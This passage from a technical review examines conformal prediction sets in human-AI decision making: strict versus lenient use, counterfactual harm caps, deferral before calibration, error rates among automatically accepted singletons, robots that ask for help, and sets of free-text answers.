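| 80 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| 95 | 85.9% | 89.5% | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| 110 | 77.1% | 85.7% | 91.9% | 92.5% |
| 125 | 60.3% | 79.2% | 86.0% | 87.4% |

The gain over conformal sets is at most 1.4 points, and at the two middle levels it is smaller than the usual variation between runs. Well-tuned sets of any kind account for almost all of the improvement over working alone.

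The gain from greedy sets was larger in artificial tasks with more labels and less reliable people. In one task with ten labels, the classifier alone was right 70% of the time and the simulated person alone 38%. The person was right 73.4% of the time with the best conformal sets and 78.2% with the greedy sets. With 50 labels and similar accuracies for the classifier and the person alone, the results were 72.7% with conformal sets and 81.8% with greedy sets. The greedy sets were longer on average, but in the cases De Toni and colleagues examined most closely, they were two to three times less likely to contain both the true label and the label the person most often mistook for it.

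These experiments also show that coverage can be a poor guide to accuracy. On the hardest task with ten labels, the greedy sets contained the true label less often than one kind of conformal set (50.2% versus 63.7% of the time) but led to higher accuracy (36.4% versus 34.0%).

Both methods had an unfair advantage in the comparison. De Toni and colleagues chose α for the conformal sets using the test cases, and they gave the greedy method the exact model that generated the simulated answers, which probably helped more. When they compared the logit model with the answers of real people using conformal sets, the model tended to overestimate accuracy, but its estimates rose and fell with α as real accuracy did. That is good enough for choosing a threshold, where only the position of the peak matters. It is less reassuring for a method that decides label by label using small differences in predicted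 accuracy.

The greedy method also has no α, so it offers no coverage guarantee. Its computation for each case grows with the fourth power of the number of labels, from about 10,000 steps for ten diagnoses to about a trillion for 1,000 categories. The method looks worth testing against tuned conformal sets when a task has a few dozen labels that people confuse in stable, well-documented ways. Otherwise, tuning the threshold is simpler and gets most of the benefit.

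### Tuning to one person instead of a group

Most of this work fits the sets to an average person. The CIFAR-10H confusion matrix pools the answers of many people, and the bandit method allows a different person to answer each case. If a generalist and a specialist at the same clinic need different coverage rates, it would make sense to tune the rate for each doctor.

The logit search can in principle choose a coverage rate for an individual doctor, since it needs only a record of that doctor's unaided answers, but one doctor's record may be too small. With ten diagnoses, a confusion matrix has 90 independent entries. A doctor with 500 past cases has an average of 50 for each diagnosis, and fewer for rare ones. With 50 cases, the estimate of a true confusion rate of 20% has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points, and a confusion with a true rate of 2% would be expected to occur only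 once. It would be sensible to start from the matrix for all the doctors and adjust it towards each doctor's own record as cases build up. The bandit method would need even more data from each doctor, because one doctor would have to supply all the cases that a group now shares.

Later papers account for differences between people in other ways. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025) uses a greedy method to choose, for each case, whose answers to use from a pool of people, given the conformal set. In simulations based on real answers to two collections of photographs, its choices were close to the best possible. *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) adjusts thresholds from case to case in response to the answers a person proposes, without modelling how that person thinks.

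Tuning for average accuracy can also hide errors that the sets cause, even when the person using them becomes more accurate overall. Suppose the generalist is right 78% of the time alone and 83.6% of the time with sets at 95% coverage. In the 5% of cases where the set omits the correct diagnosis, a generalist who must choose from the set will be wrong, including on patients they would have diagnosed correctly alone. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) therefore chooses the threshold with a separate control on how often the sets cause errors the person would not have made alone.

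## Requiring the person to answer from the set or letting them go outside it

Lenient use, which lets the person answer outside the set, is a simpler way to avoid such errors. The case for strict use is that people may use this freedom badly. De Toni and colleagues restrict the choice because good results would otherwise depend on the person understanding when to answer from the set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez note that helping people understand when to use a model's single prediction has proved hard. They also point out that professionals already work under similar restrictions, such as automated aircraft systems that prevent pilots from taking certain actions.

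Lenient use can help because the person may know something the model does not. If a patient mentions a long flight and a swollen leg, strict use can force the doctor to ignore the most useful fact available. But the freedom to leave the set helps only if people use it in the right cases, and they often follow a set even when every label in it is wrong.

### An experiment with both rules

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez compared the two rules in the study that supplied the answers for their threshold search. They recruited 2,751 people on Prolific, who gave 194,407 answers about 1,200 noisy photographs in 16 categories, such as bear, clock and truck. They used VGG-19 as the classifier and 120 of the photographs as calibration data. On the other 1,080, the classifier's top label was right 84.8% of the time. People without help were right 76.0% of the time.

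The questions were multiple choice. In the strict version, the options were the labels in the set. The lenient version added an "Other" option, which let people pick a label outside the set. Both versions included every set that a threshold could produce for each photograph, which made 19,200 combinations of photograph and set. If a set was empty, people in both versions chose from all 16 labels.

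These answers gave a curve for each rule showing how often people were right at each miss rate α. The curves have to meet at both ends. At α = 0, every set is the full list, so there is nothing outside it to choose. As α approaches 1, most sets are empty and people see the full list instead, so under both rules they become as accurate as people working alone. Between these ends, the strict curve was higher at every competitive value of α. A poor choice of α therefore can't explain why lenient use was less accurate, because strict use was more accurate even at the value where lenient use did best.

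Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez showed the curves in a graph but did not state how many points strict use gained. They also did not report assigning people to the two versions at random, so differences between the groups could account for part of the gap.

### Why strict use won

In an appendix, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain the result by counting answers under lenient use. People sometimes gave the right answer when the set omitted it, which strict use would have prevented. But at each value of α, they more often gave a wrong answer when the set contained the right one.

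This count does not fully explain the result. Some of the wrong answers may have been labels inside the set, which strict use does not prevent. Strict use helps only when someone would otherwise answer from outside a set that contains the right label, and would pick that label if restricted to the set.

Suppose the set contains the truth in 950 of 1,000 cases. Under lenient use, people get 100 of those 950 wrong but 20 of the other 50 right, so they are right 870 times. If 40 of the 100 errors came from leaving a set that contained the truth, and staying would have corrected 30 of them, people would be right 880 times under strict use. If only 15 errors came from leaving, and staying would have corrected 12, the strict total would be 862, and lenient use would be better. The appendix's count would be 100 wrong answers against 20 right ones in both situations, so the evidence for strict use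 comes from the accuracy curves.

If people who stay in the set answer the same way under both rules, strict use is more accurate when

c × w × r > (1 − c) × e,

where

- c is the coverage,
- w is the share of correct sets that the person would leave,
- r is the chance that the person would have been right in those cases by staying, and
- e is the chance that the person finds the true label when the set omits it.

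With c = 0.95, r = 0.75 and e = 0.40, strict use is better if the person would leave more than 2.8% of the correct sets. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, which used the lenient rule, people went outside the emotion sets for about 8% of comments. If they did so regardless of whether the set was right, they also left about 8% of the correct sets, well above the 2.8% threshold.

### From crowd workers to professionals

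The experiment is fairly good evidence for using strict sets with crowd workers on image tasks, but much weaker evidence for requiring doctors to answer from the set. It used one collection of photographs and one classifier. The participants saw the same picture as the model, so they had no extra information to justify answering outside the set, and they were less accurate than the classifier. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez call for studies with professionals such as doctors, but warn that these would be expensive, since their own study cost £7,150 without including any professionals.

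A specialist who finds the true diagnosis in 80% of the cases where the set omits it has e = 0.80. With the other numbers unchanged, strict use is then better only if she would otherwise answer outside more than 5.6% of the sets that contain the true diagnosis. If coverage fell to 80% because the patients had changed since calibration, that threshold would rise to 27%. Strict use is therefore risky for a skilled person when nobody checks coverage regularly.

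A hospital could measure these rates before choosing a rule. In a pilot on old cases, it could ask each doctor for two answers, one from the set and one with no restriction, and compare how often each is right. The first answer may influence the second, so half the doctors should give the unrestricted answer first.

### Errors that the system causes

Suppose people are right in 760 of 1,000 cases working alone and in 850 with strict sets, and that the set omits the true label in 20 of those 760 cases. The 760 matches the experiment, and the other numbers are invented. The system produces a net gain of 90 right answers, but those 20 patients are worse off than they would have been without it.

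*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, by Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, measures such losses. A case counts as counterfactual harm if the person is right alone but would have been wrong with the system. In symbols, the harm for one case is

max(0, A − B),

where A is 1 if the person is right alone and 0 otherwise, and B is the same for the person with the system. A system's harm is the average over all cases. Gains do not offset losses, because a case where the system corrects an error counts as 0 rather than −1.

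This definition starts from the answers people give without the system, so a designer can estimate harm beforehand from records of unaided work. For that reason, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez prefer their definition to an earlier one by Richens and colleagues, which starts from answers given with the system. Under the earlier definition, a hospital would have to put the system into use to find out how much harm it does.

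The estimate depends on an assumption about how the same people would have answered with the sets. The next table divides the 1,000 cases by whether the person answers correctly without the set and whether the set contains the correct answer.

| | Truth in the set | Truth not in the set | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right alone | 740 | 20 | 760 |
| Wrong alone | 210 | 30 | 240 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

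Strict use is certain to cause harm in the 20 cases in the top row where the set omits the truth. The assumption is needed to determine how many of the 740 people who were right alone, and whose set contains the truth, would now be wrong.

Under counterfactual monotonicity, anyone who is right with a longer list is also right with a shorter one that still contains the correct answer. Working alone is the same as choosing from the full list, so all 740 stay right and the harm is 20/1,000, or exactly 2%.

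Interventional monotonicity is weaker because it concerns only averages. It allows some of the 740 to go wrong, as long as at least as many other people improve on the same kind of case. The limit on the harm comes from three steps:

1. Among the 950 cases where the set contains the truth, the number harmed can't exceed the number of wrong answers given with the system.
2. By the assumption, the expected number of those wrong answers is no higher than when people work alone, which is 210.
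3. Adding the 20 certain losses gives at most 230 harmed cases, or 23%.

The harm is therefore somewhere between 2% and 23%, a range too wide to reassure a hospital. It would reach 23% only if 210 people who were right without the set became wrong with it, and all 210 who were wrong without it became right. Overall accuracy would then be only 74%.

If the hospital has tested the system and knows that people get 850 cases right with it, it can calculate a tighter limit on harm. All 850 must be among the 950 cases with the truth in the set, so people get the other 100 wrong. Harm is then at most 100 + 20 = 120 cases, or 12%. This limit does not need the monotonicity assumption, but it does require people to use the system in a trial, which the original method was meant to avoid.

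Lenient use would not eliminate the harm, because some of the 20 people would find the true label outside the set but others would follow the set and be wrong. The designer could not tell from unaided answers how many would do each.

### Capping the harm

A designer who accepts counterfactual monotonicity can use conformal risk control to limit expected harm to a chosen maximum. Ordinary conformal prediction controls how often a set omits the correct answer. Conformal risk control extends this to other losses that never rise as the sets grow. Here the loss is 1 if the person answered correctly without the set and the set omits the correct answer, and 0 otherwise.

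1. Collect n past cases with the true label and the person's unaided answer.
2. For each possible threshold, build the sets and count the harmful cases, k.
3. Keep the thresholds for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) is no higher than the cap.
4. Use whichever of these makes people most accurate.

Adding 1 to the numerator counts the next case as harmful, because its outcome is unknown. If the designer knew the outcome, they could choose the shortest sets that kept the average loss over all n + 1 cases within the cap. If the cases are exchangeable, the next one is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss would equal that average. Counting the next case as harmful can only make the sets longer, which can only reduce the harm.

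With 1,000 past cases and a cap of 2%, a threshold passes if it harmed at most 19 people, since harming 20 would give 21/1,001, or 2.1%. With 120 cases and a cap of 1%, it passes only if it harmed nobody, since harming one person would give 2/121, or 1.7%.

High coverage also limits harm, because only some misses are harmful. A designer could keep harm within 2% by requiring 98% coverage. In the example, 95% coverage also keeps harm to 2%, because people would have got 30 of the 50 missed cases wrong anyway. Capping harm directly therefore allows shorter sets. The fourth step doesn't break the guarantee either, because every threshold that passes gives sets at least as long as the shortest allowed.

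Under interventional monotonicity, the designer has to cap the upper limit on harm instead. One part of this limit, the 20 cases, shrinks as the sets get longer. The other part, the 210 cases, grows because longer sets contain the truth in more of the cases that people get wrong alone. The method divides the cap between the two parts and allows only thresholds that keep each part within its share.

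This version looks impractical for the noisy photographs. With VGG-19, the upper limit was about 23% at every threshold, including the one that shows the full list. The full list can't cause harm, since people choose from it as they would alone. The 23% at that threshold is the share of photographs that people get wrong without help. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez acknowledge that the gap between the lower and upper limits is often large.

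### What the cap costs in accuracy

To measure the trade-off, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez used 32,431 answers that 145 people gave without help, about the same photographs at four noise levels. They left out the noisiest level, where people did poorly. They built sets with five image classifiers from the 2010s and tried caps of 1% and 5%, using 10% of the photographs for calibration. They repeated each test 50 times with random splits. They used the logit model of choice to estimate how accurate people would be with the sets.

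Every system that removed any labels caused some harm. At the highest of the three remaining noise levels, where people alone were right 77.1% of the time, the most accurate thresholds did not satisfy the 1% cap for any of the five classifiers, whose own accuracy ranged from 69.1% to 84.6%. There was hardly any trade-off at the two lower noise levels, where people alone were right 86% and 90% of the time.

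The accepted thresholds usually kept harm within the cap, but the method also rejected many that would have been safe. It rejected fewer of these when it had more calibration data. With a 1% cap, the method more often accepted thresholds whose harm was close to 1% when the calibration set was larger, and these happened to be the most accurate. Some of the accuracy lost under the cap is therefore due to too little data, and a hospital could avoid that loss by collecting more.

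The answers from the 2,751 people who had used sets showed the same trade-off. Their accuracy differed from the logit model's estimates but followed the same trend. The harm figures still depended on assuming counterfactual monotonicity, which no experiment can confirm. The measure also gives all errors equal weight, so a missed embolism counts no more than a mistake about bronchitis.

A 1% cap on counterfactual harm seems worth having where errors are serious and calibration data are plentiful. It would be odd to require it only of prediction sets, because deferral also causes counterfactual harm whenever the model wrongly answers a case that the person would have got right.

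### Restricted choice in a game of many moves

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) applied strict use to a task where each choice affects the next. The task is a game about a wildfire in a forest of 100 tiles. At each step the player puts out the fire on one burning tile, while fire on the others may spread to neighbouring tiles. The score is the number of healthy tiles at the end.

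An AI agent, a Deep Q-Network, gives each burning tile a value. The system scales these values so that the best tile has 1 and the worst has 0, and lets the player choose any tile whose scaled value is within ε of the best. If the top three tiles have values of 1, 0.95 and 0.60 and ε is 0.10, the player can choose either of the first two. At ε = 1 the player can choose any burning tile, and near ε = 0 the AI in effect plays alone. These sets have no coverage guarantee, because the game has no labelled right answer for each move.

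Adding a small random boost to the value of every tile except the best makes the average result change smoothly with ε, so nearby values of ε give similar results. The search for the best ε can use this. It tests the midpoint of each half of the range, discards any part that does clearly worse than the best part, splits each remaining part in half, and repeats with more games.

The study had 1,600 people play ten games each. At the best ε, people with the system earned a reward 29.65% higher than people playing without restrictions and 2.31% higher than the AI alone. The reward is roughly minus the number of tiles lost, so people with the system lost about 30% fewer tiles than people without it. The advantage over the AI is small, and would be about 0.7 of a tile if the AI lost 30 tiles on average.

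The best of dozens of settings also tends to look a little better than it is, because its lead is partly due to chance. But with ε between 0.08 and 0.12, aided people did better than both the AI and unaided people, and both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.01). The improvement over the AI is notable because the AI was far better than people playing alone.

The comparison did not include players who saw the AI's preferred tiles but could choose others. It therefore shows that restricting players' choices can work better than giving them no help, but not that it works better than giving them the same information as advice. Straitouri and colleagues describe the game as a toy task and call for studies of real tasks.

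Paat and Shen extend strict use to several experts, each of whom must answer from the set. This weakens the usual benefit of a second opinion. If the set omits the true diagnosis, every expert will be wrong, and some may agree on the same wrong answer. It seems safer to let at least one of them see the case without the set.

### Override and responsibility

A doctor who must answer from the set may have to enter a diagnosis she believes is wrong. It would be unfair to hold her responsible for that error, since greater skill could not have prevented it. Whoever chose the threshold accepted a certain share of such errors in advance.

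*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026) argues that every AI diagnostic system should let a patient or clinician request a human review before its output leads to clinical action. It discusses autonomous diagnostic agents in sub-Saharan Africa rather than prediction sets, and it treats override as a condition of deployment that buyers should verify. A strict set with one label would fail this condition if the doctor could only confirm the label. Her presence would make the system look supervised, although she could not change the result.

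A hospital could require doctors to answer from the set but give them a button that sends the case to a colleague, who can choose any diagnosis and doesn't see the set. Doctors would still have to judge when to distrust the set, but a mistaken request would lead to an unnecessary review instead of a wrong diagnosis. In the example with 1,000 cases, suppose the doctors refer 15 of the 20 patients whom the sets would harm, and 60 others whose sets were right. The hospital then pays for 75 reviews to prevent at most 15 errors among those 20 patients. The reviews could be worth the money for catching an embolism, but probably not for labelling photographs.

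## Large sets and the cost of human effort

A second opinion takes a colleague's time, but reading a set takes time too, and reading a long set can take longer than judging the case without it. Sets are longest when the classifier is weak, the target coverage is high and there are many labels. *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) confirms for language models that sets are longer when the coverage is higher or the model is weaker.

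Babbar and colleagues give an example from CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. With a WideResNet that was right about 65% of the time, 20% of the APS sets had more than 15 labels. Some sets can be this large even when the average is small. In their main experiments, which used a 10% miss rate, the average APS set had only 4.6 labels. If a fifth of those sets had at least 16 labels, the rest must have averaged fewer than two.

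A person given a 16-label set has to compare 16 possibilities, many of which they would never have considered. They would have ruled out most of the excluded labels anyway. So a long set can take a lot of reading and give little information.

### The hours behind 1,000 cases

In this invented example, a clinic has 1,000 cases, and a doctor needs 60 seconds to judge one without help. The classifier produces 700 singletons that take the doctor 10 seconds each to check, 200 small sets that take 30 seconds each, and 100 large sets that take 70 seconds each.

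| Design | What the doctor does | Total time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No model | 1,000 cases at 60 seconds | 16 h 40 min |
| Deferral | 200 deferred cases at 60 seconds | 3 h 20 min |
| Sets for every case | 700 at 10 seconds, 200 at 30, 100 at 70 | 5 h 33 min |
| Mixed | 200 small sets at 30 seconds, 100 deferred cases at 60 | 3 h 20 min |

In the mixed design, the system accepts single-label sets automatically, shows the doctor the small sets, and defers cases with large sets. This design takes as long as deferral, but the doctor judges 300 cases instead of 200.

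The mixed design saves 2 hours 13 minutes compared with showing every set. Most of that (1 hour 57 minutes) comes from not showing the singletons. Deferring the cases with large sets saves only 17 minutes, because a case takes ten seconds longer with a large set than with no set. A clinic should time its own staff before relying on such a calculation, since sets did not reliably save time in the trials with the public.

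### Errors among the cases that nobody checks

The saving therefore depends on accepting singletons without a check, and the coverage guarantee doesn't determine how often singletons are right. With a miss rate of 5%, about 50 of the 1,000 sets omit the true diagnosis. All 50 could be singletons, in which case 7.1% of the 700 automatic answers would be wrong. The highest possible error rate among singletons is the miss rate divided by the share of cases that get a singleton, so it rises quickly when singletons are rare. If only 200 of the 1,000 sets were singletons, up to 25% of those 200 could be wrong.

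With only two possible labels, the worst case is close to what actually happens. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, study a system that accepts singletons and rejects everything else. A set with both labels is always right and an empty set is always wrong, so every other miss has to be a singleton. The error rate among singletons is therefore

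(miss rate − share of empty sets) / share of singletons.

With 700 singletons, 300 double sets and no empty ones, this gives exactly 7.1%. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues point out that earlier papers used several formulas for this rate, none quite right. The best one was only approximately correct for a system calibrated once, and only with plenty of calibration data, because it ignored how coverage varies between calibration samples.

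With ten diagnoses, some of the misses will be in sets with more than one diagnosis, so the error rate among singletons is usually below the limit. How far below depends on the classifier and can't be determined from overall coverage.

The hospital can get a stronger guarantee by calibrating only on accepted cases. It first fixes a rule for accepting a case, such as a top probability of at least 0.90, without looking at the calibration data. It then drops every calibration case that fails the rule and computes the threshold from the rest. New cases that pass the rule are exchangeable with the calibration cases that passed it, so the 5% miss rate applies to this group. If 700 cases pass, at most 35 sets will omit the truth on average, instead of 50.

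Some of the 700 new sets will have two labels or none, and those cases go to the doctor. If 650 are still singletons, at most 35 of them are wrong, or 5.4%. That is a clear improvement on 7.1%, but still above 5% because the singletons are again a selected group.

The rule "accept every singleton" doesn't work here, because the threshold that determines which cases are singletons depends on the calibration data. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) develops prediction sets with a guarantee that applies to the selected cases even when the selection rule uses the calibration and test data.

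A simpler check is to freeze the threshold and count errors among the singletons in a fresh batch of labelled cases. If 14 of 700 singletons are wrong, the estimated error rate is 2%, and the hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3.1%. This check is probably better for most hospitals because it measures the error rate they care about and needs no new theory.

The check matters more if the designer tries to produce more singletons. Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2025), in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, argue that sets of two or more labels are disproportionately burdensome because they may require a person to step in. Their score adds a penalty of 1 for any set with more than one label, plus a small penalty λ for every label, and subtracts an amount for each unit of probability in the set. Calibration determines how large that amount must be to reach the target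 coverage.

The likeliest diagnoses for the patient with the cough have probabilities of 0.46, 0.27, 0.14 and 0.05. If λ is 0.1, the best set is pneumonia alone once the credit is large enough to justify any label, and it grows to four diagnoses when the credit passes about 2.83. Sets of two or three are never best for this patient, because a second label brings the full charge of 1 and further labels add little to it.

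In tests on photographs and multiple-choice questions, the method produced more singletons than standard scores, sometimes by over 20%, with little effect on the average set size. But the guarantee is still an average over all sets, so it may not hold for singletons alone. If the patient with the cough gets a singleton, that answer has only a 46% chance of being right by the classifier's estimate. A doctor who reads it may notice the problem, but no one would check it if the system accepted singletons automatically.

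### Deferring first and calibrating on the rest

A designer can remove the long sets, rather than the easy cases, from the doctor's work. The obvious way is to compute all the sets and defer the cases with the longest ones. Babbar and colleagues object that the person may be bad at those cases and that the coverage guarantee no longer applies to the cases that remain.

Coverage falls only slightly if the system defers few cases. In the clinic, deferring the 100 cases with large sets would leave at most 50 misses among the other 900, a miss rate of 5.6% instead of 5%. The objection about the person's ability seems more serious, because cases that are hard for the model tend to be hard for people too.

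Their own method, D-CP, decides which cases to defer before it builds any sets:

1. Train the classifier together with a deferral policy, for example by Mozannar and Sontag's method.
2. Remove from the calibration data every case that the policy would defer.
3. Compute the threshold from the remaining calibration cases.
4. For a new case, apply the policy. If it defers, the person gets no set. Otherwise, they get a set built with the new threshold.

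The coverage guarantee still holds because the deferral policy is fixed before calibration and depends only on the case itself. The calibration cases and new cases it keeps therefore come from the same population. The guarantee applies only to these cases, and accuracy on the deferred ones depends entirely on the person.

The hospital with 19 calibration patients shows why the sets usually shrink. Its threshold was 0.83, so the sets included diagnoses with a probability of at least 0.17. Suppose the policy defers the four patients whose true diagnoses had the highest scores. With 15 patients left and a 90% target, the threshold is the largest remaining score, 0.59. A diagnosis now needs a probability of at least 0.41 to be included, so the patient with the cough gets one diagnosis instead of two.

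Deferral does not always shrink the sets. If the policy instead deferred the patients with scores of 0.59, 0.66, 0.74 and 0.83, and kept the one with 0.95, the threshold would rise to 0.95 and the same patient would get four diagnoses. This could happen if the model is confidently wrong about a patient and the policy doesn't defer that patient. Babbar and colleagues offer a proof that the sets contain fewer wrong labels whenever the classifier does better on average on the remaining cases. The proof has a gap, because the threshold depends on the worst scores, not on the average. Here the average score falls from 0.35 to 0.25 while the threshold rises.

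D-CP also needs more calibration data, because it throws some away. At a deferral rate of 20%, a hospital that wants 1,000 usable calibration cases has to label 1,250.

### Set sizes and accuracy with D-CP

Babbar and colleagues tested D-CP on CIFAR-100 with a WideResNet, a 10% miss rate and a simulated person who was right 70% of the time. The three columns on the right show the average set size for cases the system did not defer.

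| Deferral rate | Model's accuracy on the rest | Accuracy of model and person | RAPS | APS | LAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 65.2% | 65.2% | 3.75 | 4.61 | 3.26 |
| 5% | 68.4% | 68.0% | 3.22 | 4.16 | 2.48 |
| 10% | 69.9% | 70.0% | 2.81 | 4.05 | 2.13 |
| 20% | 73.0% | 72.3% | 2.36 | 2.93 | 2.07 |

Deferring a fifth of the photographs cut the average set size by more than a third under all three scores. On CIFAR-10H, which has ten categories, the average RAPS set shrank from 1.91 labels to 1.49 at the same deferral rate, and accuracy rose from 82.0% to 89.4%.

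The combined accuracy of model and person counts the model's top label on the cases it keeps and the person's answer on the others, so it measures ordinary deferral, not the use of prediction sets. On CIFAR-100, the simulated person would have been right 70% of the time without any model, and the combination at 20% deferral improves on that by only about two percentage points.

The results for five simulated people voting on the deferred photographs can't be right as printed. They show 79.0% accuracy at 20% deferral, but if the model is right on 73.0% of the photographs it keeps, even perfect answers on the rest would give only 78.4%. In that test, the deferral rate or the model must have differed from the one stated.

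As with other prediction sets, the person still sees every case unless the designer also accepts singletons automatically. If so, the earlier limit on errors among singletons still applies, but it is calculated over the non-deferred cases instead of all cases.

### What people did with the shorter sets

Babbar and colleagues tested whether people benefit by recruiting 60 participants on Prolific and showing them 15 photographs from CIFAR-100. Half of the participants saw ordinary RAPS sets. The other half saw D-CP sets for 12 photographs and, for the remaining three, a message that the classifier was unsure and had left the answer to them.

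People with D-CP were right 76% of the time, compared with 67% for people with ordinary sets (p = 0.002). The D-CP group also rated the predictions as more useful (7.9 against 6.3 out of 10) and trusted the model more (8.0 against 6.9), though they were no more confident in their answers. On the 12 photographs where both groups had a set, people were right 88% of the time with the shorter sets and 81% with the longer ones (p = 0.058).

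As in their first study, the choice of photographs biased the comparison. On the 12, both sets always contained the correct label and the D-CP set was always shorter, while on the three deferred photographs the ordinary set always omitted the correct label. The study is therefore better evidence about how people react to each kind of set than about how much D-CP would help in practice.

On the three deferred photographs, the ordinary sets contained only wrong labels. One photograph showed a forest, and its set contained willow tree, snake, ray, crocodile and lizard. Participants could answer outside the set, but 93% of their answers were wrong labels from it, so at most 7% were right. The overall averages imply that people who saw no set got roughly 28% of these photographs right.

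The 93% comes from only three photographs, so the exact figure means little. The participants had also just read that the classifier was 90% sure the answer was in the set. Still, the result suggests that lenient use may not protect people from a bad set.

The longer, ordinary sets also seem to have misled people when they included the correct label. On the other 12 photographs, people given these sets chose a wrong label from the set 19% of the time, which accounts for nearly all of their errors. People given the shorter sets did so 6% of the time, which accounts for about half of their errors.

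### Set size as a signal to call a person

A system can use the size of the set to decide whether to involve a person. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes such a system, called KnowNo, for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. Its planner was PaLM-2L, a Google language model.

Suppose someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter has a metal bowl and a plastic one. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability, and conformal prediction selects a set of options. If the set has only one option, the robot acts. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose from the set. If no option in the set is right, the person stops the robot.

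Under these rules, the robot fails only when the set omits the right option, so 85% coverage means a task completion rate of at least 85%. Ren and colleagues wanted 99% confidence that this would hold for a robot calibrated only once. With their 400 calibration examples, they had to aim for about 89% coverage.

Tasks with several steps need a stricter threshold. If each of ten steps had independent coverage of 95%, all ten sets would contain the right action only about 60% of the time. KnowNo therefore gives each calibration task the score of its worst step. A threshold computed from these scores covers every step of a new task at the chosen rate, but the sets are larger. *CoFineLLM* (2025) also calibrates on the worst step, and fine-tunes the language model for use with conformal prediction.

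The table shows results on real robots. "Simple Set" adds up the model's uncalibrated probabilities until the total passes a cut-off, which the researchers chose to give the same rate of correct plans.

| Task and method | Correct plans | Average set | Asked for help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting toy food, KnowNo | 76% | 1.72 | 58% of steps |
| Sorting toy food, Simple Set | 76% | 2.04 | 72% of steps |
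| Sorting toy food, no help | 41% | – | never |
| Kitchen tasks, KnowNo | 87% | 2.22 | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen tasks, Simple Set | 87% | 2.38 | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen tasks, no help | 62% | – | never |

KnowNo asked for help less often than the uncalibrated method, but it still asked often. In the kitchen, it asked for help in two-thirds of tasks, although the model's first choice was right in 62% of all kitchen tasks. It therefore asked for help it didn't need in at least 29% of them. When sorting food, it needed help at some point in 92% of trials.

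A worse model makes more work for the person. Ren and colleagues replaced PaLM-2L with GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the last two options regardless of content. The guarantee still held, and the rate of correct plans stayed at 87%, because people answered more of the questions. The average set grew to 2.50 options and the help rate rose to 86%.

The guarantee covers all tasks together, as it did in the clinic. The robot acted alone in 33% of kitchen tasks and 13% of all plans were wrong, so up to 39% of its unassisted actions could have been wrong. These errors also matter more than the others, because no one is asked before the robot acts. When a set of three omits the right option, the person sees the problem and stops the robot, but when a set contains only one option and it is wrong, the robot carries it out, for example by putting the metal bowl in the microwave.

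Ren and colleagues assume that the person always helps correctly. If people chose the wrong option in 5% of the kitchen requests, the completion rate could fall by about three percentage points. The guarantee also assumes that the robot can carry out the plan. In the kitchen, it completed only 76% of tasks because it failed to carry out some correct plans.

### Asking less often

Later systems use different rules for when to ask a person. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) translates instructions into formal logic for a robot. When the prediction set has more than one option, the system consults a second language model, keeps only the options in both models' sets, and asks a person if several remain. This reduces requests to people, but the combined set omits the correct option whenever either model's set does. Two sets with 95% coverage guarantee only 90% coverage when combined, so each model needs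 a higher coverage target.

In *ENCP* (2026), a robot that navigates by verbal instructions asks for help only when its prediction set exceeds a size budget. A budget of two or three would avoid many requests, but the robot then has to pick one action from the set on its own, and the coverage guarantee doesn't apply to that choice. The tests used a simulated helper that always knew the right action, and no human operators.

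For some tasks, a model can do little without human help. In *Seeing with Partial Certainty* (2025), a robot has to recognise which room it is in. It succeeded about 12% of the time without help, and every time with a method that always asked. Conformal sets let the designer choose any point between the two, but with a model this weak, nearly all of the success has to come from the person.

*INSIGHT* (2025) studies models that turn images and instructions directly into robot movements. It compares its own method with conformal baselines that set a 20% limit on how often the robot fails to ask for help when it needs it. That limit formally holds only if the robot works in the conditions it was calibrated for.

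### Sets of free-text answers

All the sets so far draw on a fixed list of labels. A language model that answers an open question has no such list, so the system has to sample answers and choose among them. KnowNo turns the question into multiple choice, with a fifth option for any answer the model didn't generate. Other methods work with the sampled text directly.

Conformal methods for free-text answers first need a definition of a correct answer, since two people can phrase the same fact differently. According to the survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), methods such as ConU (2024) count an answer as correct if it means the same as the official one. In practice, this is usually decided by using another model to score the similarity of the two texts, so the guarantee applies to that score. An answer with the right drug but the wrong dose might score as highly similar, and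 a set containing it would count as a success.

The bigger difficulty is that the right answer may not be among the samples, so showing all of them doesn't guarantee 100% coverage the way showing a full list of ten diagnoses does. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, use calibration questions to estimate the lowest achievable miss rate. If none of the samples is correct for 15% of the questions, no choice among the samples can bring the miss rate below about 15%. Their method guarantees coverage only for target miss rates no lower than this minimum.

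The tests used five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and sampled 20 answers to each question. Coverage generally reached feasible targets and fell short of infeasible ones. Sampling more answers lowered the floor, but with diminishing returns. A stricter definition of a correct answer raised the floor and made the sets larger.

Sampled answers often repeat one another in different words, which wastes the reader's time. Li and colleagues merge answers that are nearly identical in meaning, which consistently shortened the sets. Merging seems worth doing in any system that shows free text to people, as long as it doesn't combine answers that give different doses.

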